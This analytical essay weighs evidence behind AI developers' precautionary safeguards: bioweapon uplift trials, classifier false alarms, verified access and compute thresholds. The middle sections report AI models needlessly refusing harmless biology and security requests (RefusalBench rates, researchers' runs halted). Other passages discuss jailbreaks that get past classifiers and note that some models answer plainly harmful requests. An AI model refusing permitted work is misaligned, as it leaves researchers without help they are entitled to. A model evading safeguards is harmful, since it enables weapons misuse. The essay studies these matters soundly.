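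When Anthropic said it "could not rule out" the danger, it meant only that it had not shown the model was safe. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said much the same in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He described the worry as a novice terrorist becoming able to make a far more destructive weapon.

The results were only part of the reason for the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put its next most advanced model under the stricter safeguards, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready in advance and expected to improve them through use. A break-even calculation should count that experience as a benefit. But because of the earlier decision, outsiders can't infer much about Opus 4 from the activation of ASL-3, since Anthropic might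 have activated it on weaker results.

The filter, at first limited to biological weapons, was one of several safeguards. Anthropic was mainly trying to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, because the specialists it consulted thought an attacker would need help over many exchanges. Slower systems checked conversations afterwards, outsiders could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors watched public forums and black markets for new ones. Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

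Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters. For example, two people had to authorise access, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its systems so that a thief would need longer to copy the large parameter file.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, stayed under the older safeguards. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70, and Anthropic judged the model to be still below the threshold. The company's tests could therefore distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one, even though they couldn't show whether the stronger one was dangerous.

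In February 2026 Anthropic reported that human trials had not settled the matter either. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped to persuade governments and other developers to act by showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its own uncertainty weakened that case, which was one reason it rewrote its policy.

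A developer can add a filter because a danger is possible, but a government will usually want stronger evidence before it restricts a whole industry, and that evidence may take years longer to emerge. A developer that has promised to stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result as safe. Promising a milder response makes it easier to be honest about the evidence.

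### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met this threshold. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company argued that improvements that look minor individually can together move a model past it.

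A developer that compares each model only with the last one could pass any threshold without noticing, and this argument guards against that mistake. But it doesn't show which model crossed the threshold, and it would apply equally well to the next model. A developer that relies on the argument should say what result would count against it.

The results for ChatGPT agent were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on questions about failed virology experiments, although even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven outside specialists thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected that inexperienced users would still need practical skill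 and judgement, and thought the system's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced attackers by months. Because the threshold is about novices, these findings are weaker evidence that the system met it than they first appear.

OpenAI staff defended the decision in public. Fortune (2025) quoted one as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. Those safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI gave its next main model, GPT-5, the same rating with the same caveat.

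In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. OpenAI had judged two earlier programming models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below that level, though at the time of the first it expected its models to reach the level soon. OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable enough but could not rule it out. It added automated monitoring and kept the most advanced uses for trusted customers. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman described the model as the company's first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His post left out the uncertainty, so a reader who saw only the post would have thought that OpenAI had established that the model was that capable.

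Anthropic and OpenAI both responded with filters and monitoring and still released their models. A fairly small chance of danger can justify such a mild response, so neither company's decision shows that the chance was large.

Anthropic was the only one of the two companies with a recent human trial to consult. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed such a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI had run an earlier study in which 100 participants did written research tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate an uplift of 1.15 from that study, but the result was not statistically significant.

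### A trial in a real laboratory

A volunteer who writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out. Some specialists think hands-on skill is a major barrier to making biological weapons, while others think people overstate its importance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random had the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet alone. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The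 staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome, which the team chose in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The difference of −1.4 percentage points is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts, starts with a plausible range for each group's success rate, 2.0 to 12.6 per cent with AI and 2.8 to 14.5 per cent without. Combining these ranges gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about −9.9 to +6.9 points. The interval includes zero, so AI may have had no effect. It also narrowly includes +6.6 points, the difference if AI doubled the internet group's success rate.

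The simplest textbook formula gives an interval of −8.8 to +6.1 points, which would narrowly exclude a doubling, but the formula is unreliable when successes are this rare. Hong and colleagues also report an interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two rates, and it too contains both no effect (1) and a doubling (2).

After the trial, the team pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. Other results were also consistent with a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models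 often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

The models in the trial did very well on written biology tests but helped participants little. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because novices can't tell a good answer from a bad one and don't know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows a technique better than text does. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of effort is probably not the whole explanation.

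The trial has limits as evidence about weapons. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. People may also become better at using AI, and developers may connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of major AI developers. It advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main outcome before participants started.

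### How large a trial would have to be

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given 90 per cent power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and at the success rate the team saw, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

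A finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence that a model is safe, because a trial with too few people will usually produce that result whatever the model can do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing instead. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter before the trial, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. The usual version checks for effects in both directions, but for weapons only the upper limit matters much, because a filter isn't needed if the model makes attackers less effective.

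By this standard, the conclusion from the laboratory trial depends on which bar is used. The upper limit of 2.62 rules out an uplift of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect of concern. It also rules out 2.8, Anthropic's lower bar for the planning trial, but not 2. The participants had access to Opus 4, so the trial is some evidence that the model did not need ASL-3. But Anthropic had set its bar for written plans, so anyone who applies it to laboratory work is choosing the bar after seeing the result.

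How many people would a trial need? Let p be the success rate without AI, and suppose that AI in truth makes no difference. To have a 95 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift of R, each group needs roughly

n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (3.29 / ln R)²

The 3.29 allows a 5 per cent risk of clearing a model whose uplift is really R, and a 5 per cent risk of failing to clear one that gives no uplift. With the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent, the formula gives these numbers:

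| Uplift to rule out | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 120 | 240 |
| 2.8 times | 290 | 580 |
| 2 times | 640 | 1,280 |
| 1.5 times | 1,870 | 3,740 |

These group sizes are approximate, and more exact methods require somewhat larger groups, especially in the first row. The required size also rises quickly if AI helps a little. If the true uplift equals the pooled estimate of 1.42, ruling out a doubling takes about 2,200 people in each group.

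Easier tasks would reduce the number of participants needed. If a quarter of the internet group succeeded, about 135 people in each group would be enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate. But easier tasks are less like making a weapon, so the result, though more precise, would be less relevant to that risk.

The right bar depends on the harm and on the constraint. Let B be the expected harm from attackers who have no AI, C the cost of the constraint and e the share of the added harm that it removes. If AI multiplies attackers' chance of success by R and they try no more often than before, it adds (R − 1) × B of expected harm. The constraint is then worth having when

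R > 1 + C / (e · B)

The filter costs $2 million and removes four-fifths of the harm. If B is $2.5 million, it is worthwhile when the uplift is above 2, so a trial of about 1,300 people could show that it is unnecessary. If B is $25 million, it is worthwhile when the uplift is above 1.1. Ruling out an uplift above 1.1 would take about 34,000 people in each group, and nobody will run such a trial.

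Suppose B is still $25 million, but the developer withholds the model altogether, which removes all the added harm and costs $50 million. Withholding the model is worthwhile only if the uplift is above 3, and a trial of about 500 people could rule out an uplift that large. Human trials of a realistic size can therefore show that an expensive constraint is unnecessary, but they will rarely show this for a cheap one when the possible harm is large.

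A developer doesn't always need that much certainty. In the example where B is $2.5 million, an uplift of 1.42 would add $1.05 million of expected harm. The filter would remove $0.84 million of that harm at a cost of $2 million. If 1.42 is a fair average of what the uplift might be, the developer can reasonably drop the filter even though its trial hasn't ruled out a doubling. But it can't claim to have shown that the model gives no meaningful help. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least 95 per cent power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The break-even rule already accounts for that difference, so applying both standards in full counts it twice.

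### Models change before trials report

OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial, and participants in the AI group got access to it before the trial ended. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between those dates. Vaccaro and colleagues list both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 for only one task, on which Opus 4.5's uplift was 1.97 and Opus 4's was 1.82. The trial is evidence about the models of mid-2025, and its upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to the models of 2026.

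Larger trials lengthen the delay. If the same laboratory took 153 people at a time for eight weeks, a trial of 1,280 would last well over a year. Running it at several sites at once would be quicker but cost more, and the sites would have to work in the same way.

Because of the delay, old trials are better evidence for having constraints than for removing them. If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, a stronger model released later will probably do so too, so the finding remains a good reason for safeguards. But the stronger model might still help them even if the trial found that the earlier one did not.

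Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on cheap tests, based on how uplift has changed with those scores in past trials. Researchers would run another human trial only when the prediction passes an agreed level or needs a spot check. This would be much faster, but there are few past trials to learn from, and they differ in their tasks and marking. The method also needs tests that models have not mastered. The laboratory trial is also a reason for caution, because models with excellent test scores made little measurable difference to what novices achieved.

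Researchers could also keep one trial running, with new volunteers joining every few weeks and using the latest model. They could compare each model with its predecessors on the same tasks, and record how far volunteers get as well as whether they finish. No single group would be large enough to show that a model is safe, but a rising trend in volunteers' performance might appear before any model was clearly dangerous.

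Until something like this exists, a clean result mainly supports lighter safeguards on the tested model and on others no more capable. To apply the result to a newer model, the developer should state in advance how much better that model can do, and on which tests, before the result stops applying. A developer that accepts only trials of its latest model will probably have replaced that model by the time the results are ready.

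## False alarms in deployed safeguards

A filter on questions and answers produces evidence much faster than a human trial, because the developer can count how much of what the filter blocked was harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI added their filters when they could not rule out that their models would help people make weapons, and have now run them for more than a year.

### How a filter works

The usual filter is a classifier, a smaller AI model that scores text by how likely it is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that Anthropic later used for ASL-3. The developer writes a list of rules, called a constitution, for what the filter should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model then writes example questions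 and answers for both categories, which the developer uses to train one classifier for questions and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score as each word arrives and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

Lowering the filter's threshold makes it stricter, so it catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals in longer conversations, then picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. This keeps the filter from annoying customers too much, but it doesn't account for how much harm a missed request would do, so it can't show whether the filter is as strict as it should be.

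### Why nearly all blocks are false alarms

A filter's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and its *detection rate* is the share of harmful requests it blocks. Its *precision* is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. A filter can do very well on both rates and still have very low precision.

Suppose users send a model 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest:

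| | Harmful | Harmless (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 10,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | 9,989,900 |

The precision is 95 / 10,095, or 0.94 per cent, so more than 99 per cent of the blocks are false alarms. The reason is that harmful requests are so rare. If b is the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · f)

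Even if the filter caught every harmful request, the share of its blocks that are correct would rise only to 0.99 per cent. For half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to block no more than about one harmless request in 105,000.

Whether a filter with a precision of 0.94 per cent is too strict depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs $1, because the user just rewords the question or looks up the answer elsewhere. The false alarms then cost $10,000 in total, or about $105 for each harmful request stopped. Suppose also that one harmful request in a million would lead to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Stopping a harmful request then saves $1,000 on average, so the filter is well worth having. If a false alarm instead costs $50, because it interrupts a researcher at work, then with the same precision each harmful request stopped costs about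 $5,300, and the filter is far too strict.

A filter can also be worth having and still be too strict. If false alarms again cost $1 each, and the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 98 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 50,000 harmless ones, the filter saves $98,000 and costs $50,000. But catching the last three harmful requests saved only $3,000, while the 40,000 extra false alarms cost $40,000, so the old threshold was better. To notice this, the developer has to know how the catch rate and the false alarm rate change with the threshold.

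### What Anthropic's filters have cost

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype, built to withstand attackers, refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. After they improved the training, partly by adding many more topics to the harmless list, a new version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74 per cent. A separate filter, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

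False alarms were more common in chemistry than these averages suggest. The chemical-weapons filter blocked 3.4 per cent of 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, about nine times the general rate. The model itself had already refused another 3.6 per cent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that needs only 3.5 per cent of the computing that Anthropic's previous generation of filters used. A very simple check reads the model's internal signals while it answers and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites an Anthropic estimate that the new filter adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing for Claude Opus 4.

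In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. This figure includes any harmful requests, but if those are rare, it is nearly the same as the false-positive rate. They report 0.073 per cent for the previous generation on real traffic, which suggests that false alarms fell by about a third. They also compare the new figure with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths, but that comparison is too generous because the two figures come from different filters and different samples.

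Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block even requests that were probably harmless. A request had to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, the classifiers blocked almost all questions.

At the launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of requests, because a session can contain many requests. A filter that flags one request in a thousand will trigger in about 5 per cent of sessions with 50 requests each.

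A false alarm in Fable 5 also inconvenienced users less than an outright refusal would have, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked question instead. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", without quite conceding that they were over-conservative. It blocked nearly all of biology so that it could release the model to everyone else, which was less restrictive than withholding the model. Whether the block was too strict depends on how well a narrower filter would have worked in June, which outsiders had no good way to check.

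### Benchmarks of needless refusal

Outsiders can't see a developer's traffic, so they write their own harmless requests and count how many a model refuses. XSTest, the first benchmark of this kind, has 250 safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000. Current models do very well on such tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models on 7,664 requests from ten public collections, reports that the classic tests of needless refusal are close to saturated, meaning they leave little room for improvement.

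Specialist questions give a very different picture. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions differ only in the protein. In one task, the harmless version names a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a bacterial toxin. Weidener and colleagues put every request to 19 models five times. The table gives the percentage that some of those models refused:

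| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Dual-use minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last column shows how well each model separates dangerous proteins from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused nearly everything. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests slightly more often than borderline ones, so something other than the protein's danger must have been triggering its refusals. But the measure counts every dual-use refusal as correct, even though those requests came with an ordinary research purpose. A scientist working on an antidote to the toxin would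 count those refusals as false alarms too.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. Weidener and colleagues conclude that this stricter behaviour did not improve detection of harmful requests. The increase in needless refusals is clear, but the evidence on detection is weak. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request and all 15 extra requests meant to be plainly harmful, so the benchmark had no room to show an improvement. It also did not test requests disguised to get past a filter, which Anthropic's classifiers are largely meant to stop.

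Even with these refusal rates, the rate across all traffic could be very low, because few people ask for help with protein design. The rates also vary widely within biology. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1 per cent of harmless requests about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6 per cent of those about designing enzymes.

### Complaints from biologists and security researchers

Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, describe getting useful answers from one provider and flat refusals from another in their own work, in the same week, for the same routine requests. They explain that a refusal can disrupt a biologist's work much more than having to reword a question would, because researchers increasingly have a language model run a chain of specialised programs, and a refusal at any step ends the whole run. In one earlier test of such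 work, three of six leading models refused every task.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security researchers have also faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

Such reports show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. They also suggest that some false alarms have serious consequences. When OpenAI's staff used a less restricted model to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, they found two unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. If a filter stops a defender from doing this kind of work, an attacker may find the flaws first, and the false alarm can then add to the harm the filter is supposed to prevent.

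### How developers find and correct false alarms

The simplest way to find false alarms is to let users appeal, but users can only report blocks they notice. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against some requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic made them visible after a backlash, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that hiding them was "the wrong tradeoff". Users now see when Opus 4.8 has answered in place of Fable 5, and programmers who use the model through their own software get a reason for the block.

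In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, asks users to report mistakes with a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. Visible safeguards are easier to correct, but ClaudeDevs warns that they are also easier to work around, so Anthropic would have to block more harmless requests until it had improved the classifiers.

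Appeals are a biased sample of blocked requests, because few people fill in a form over a minor inconvenience, and someone who has switched to another company's model has no reason to. A developer should therefore also have reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests. In the example with 10 million requests, a sample of 500 blocked requests would contain about five harmful ones, which is enough to show that the precision is very low.

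Harmful requests that a filter misses are much harder to find than false alarms. The filter let through five harmful requests among almost 10 million, so reviewers would have to read about two million allowed requests to find each one. Developers instead estimate the detection rate with test attacks, but they can't be sure that real attackers behave like their testers. A developer that adjusts its filter based only on the errors it can count will tend to make the filter too loose.

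Reviewing requests also reduces users' privacy. According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to reduce false positives and partly to detect complex attacks.

A developer that knows which harmless requests a filter blocks can narrow the filter. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it began to let every user search source code for security flaws. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* also reports the company's claim that it had cut false positives in cybersecurity by 60 per cent.

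The claim is hard to interpret because Anthropic defines a false positive in two ways. When it explains the safety margin, Anthropic counts any blocked request that was harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model counts only unintended blocks, which excludes harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests, 6,000 of them on purpose. Cutting the unintended blocks by 60 per cent would spare only 2,400 of the 10,000. The system card says Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, so the number of deliberate blocks may still be large.

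### Verified access

Some requests don't contain enough information for even a perfect filter to decide whether to block them. A request for help breaking into a company's network is routine if it comes from a tester the company hired and criminal if it comes from a thief, so the developer has to know who is asking. Anthropic exempted some users from its ASL-3 filters from the start, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes that check who applicants are before relaxing safeguards for them.

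Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5.1 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Biologists can apply for access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic said a programme for security researchers would follow soon. For the previous model, Mythos 5, the company planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for a few biologists but keep the filters against hacking. Keeping the hacking filters would limit the damage if someone misused a biologist's account.

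OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model, without the usual cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised security tasks. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring and limits on what they use the model for. Since 1 September 2026, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in.

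OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI chose high-risk requests, which are reasonable to refuse when the user could be anyone, so the ordinary model's 98.5 per cent refusal rate is not a false-positive rate. More surprisingly, removing the filters made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses these requests because of its training, so a count of what the filters blocked would miss nearly all of the refusals.

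Verified access works best when a small group of people who rarely mean harm receive a large share of the false alarms. Suppose verified researchers send 100,000 of the 10 million requests in the example, and the filter wrongly blocks 5 per cent of theirs. They then receive 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. If they send only one of the 100 harmful requests, exempting them from the filter halves the false alarms and lets through at most one more harmful request.

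Exemptions for verified users do little for people who can't get verified. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to companies and individuals in the United States, so a biologist in Nairobi still has to use Fable 5.1 and its filters. Exemptions also attract attackers, who can gain more from one verified account than from many ordinary ones. A rise in exempt users is therefore good news about false alarms only if the developer keeps checking what they do.

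### Whether the category needed a filter at all

The example assumed that 100 of the requests were harmful, but in practice reviewers call a request harmful if it falls into a category the developer has decided to guard. If the model gives attackers no uplift in that category, even a filter with perfect precision prevents no harm, whereas a filter with 1 per cent precision may be worthwhile if the uplift is large. Reviewers cannot tell how much uplift the model gives by reading the blocked requests. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether cautious biology filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly obstruct research.

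Anthropic's case for biology safeguards in Fable 5.1 depends on its judgment that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It kept the same biology safeguards as for Fable 5.

Attackers may also be able to get the same help from another model. Weidener and colleagues tried 75 times to get each model to answer their plainly harmful requests. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once, so an attacker whom Claude refuses can use either one for anything that doesn't require Claude's greater ability.

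## What compute thresholds catch as models change

A compute threshold applies to a whole model, whereas a filter checks a finished model's conversations one at a time. A developer can tell before training starts whether its model will exceed the threshold. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

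### Why regulators count computation

Capability tests, an alternative to compute thresholds, need a finished model and may not settle whether it is dangerous, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Training computation is a rough guide to ability because language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more of it, a pattern known as "scaling laws". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) adds that computation is easier to quantify than other inputs to AI development, which makes it a useful first filter for models that deserve a closer look. European lawmakers also expected developers to know early that a model would pass the threshold, because developers have to reserve computing in advance, as Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains.

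Only developers can easily measure how much computation a model used, and many don't publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, looks for large models from lesser-known developers partly by checking any model whose test scores at least match those of the weakest models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the reverse of how regulators use computation to estimate ability, and it becomes less reliable as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

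### Reporting duties and bans

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports no known model above that threshold at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, came out the following month, so the order provides almost no evidence about whether its threshold was too strict.

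The European threshold has had more effect. According to Out-Law, the provider of a model above it must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. Those duties start at about 10²³ FLOP, and The Stack reported in 2025 that Epoch had found at least 201 models of that size.

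None of these duties forbids anyone to release a model, so the threshold needs less evidence than a ban would. Suppose a model above the line has a 1 per cent chance of enabling a harm of $10 billion. Testing and reporting would cost $5 million and halve the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. A ban would remove all $100 million but cost, say, $500 million in lost use. With these numbers, testing is worthwhile if the chance of enabling the harm is above 0.1 per cent, and a ban only if it is above 5 per cent. A regulator could plausibly infer from a measure as rough as training computation that a model's chance is above 0.1 per cent, but is much less likely to be able to infer that it is above 5 per cent.

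Specialists seem to hold a similar view. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, reports a survey from autumn 2024 in which 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that some thresholds should use training compute averaged 0.28 and had the widest spread of answers in the survey. But the experts broadly agreed (1.20) that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable, and they were fairly positive about requiring further risk assessment above a compute threshold (0.97).

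Survey respondents in the private sector averaged −0.17 on whether compute should be used to pick out systems for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would have to pay for that scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap, but people who work at them may also know better how weakly compute is related to danger. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the gap depends on a small number of people. The survey also took place before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for getting strong results with comparatively little compute, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

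### How many models exceed the thresholds

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would have passed each line by the end of each year. The table gives their median estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
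| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning first estimated how much computation the world will use for AI. Past growth in training suggested that the total would rise 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast based on chips and data centres suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

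Kumar and Manning then divided this training budget among models of different sizes. In the past, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest have used roughly 90 per cent of the budget, and models in the next band down about 9 per cent. Their simulation filled each band with randomly chosen models until it had used up the band's share, and they ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The result depends heavily on how much of the budget goes to the largest model. If that model takes half, at most one other model can be as large, but if it takes 5 per cent, there could be 20 models of that size. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between these two values, which is one reason their ranges are so wide.

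As a check, the forecasters ran the simulation for 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within the 90 per cent ranges. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast will hold. But they had fitted the model to data that included those years, so the check is weaker than it sounds.

Later counts are a better test. Epoch's database had 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, and by mid-April 2025 Epoch counted about 30, with two above 10²⁶. About six new models in three and a half months almost exactly matches the pace of the median forecast, which adds 22 over all of 2025. This is encouraging, but a few months is too short to tell whether growth will speed up as the forecast requires. In June 2025, Epoch projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, slightly more than Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's data, so their agreement isn't independent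 confirmation.

The EU could regulate more or fewer models than any of these figures. Epoch's database leaves out models that few people cite or use, so the forecasts are probably too low. But some models never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether the law treats image and video generators as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for a new one. Out-Law reports that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, though the AI Office knew of no modification that large when it set the rule.

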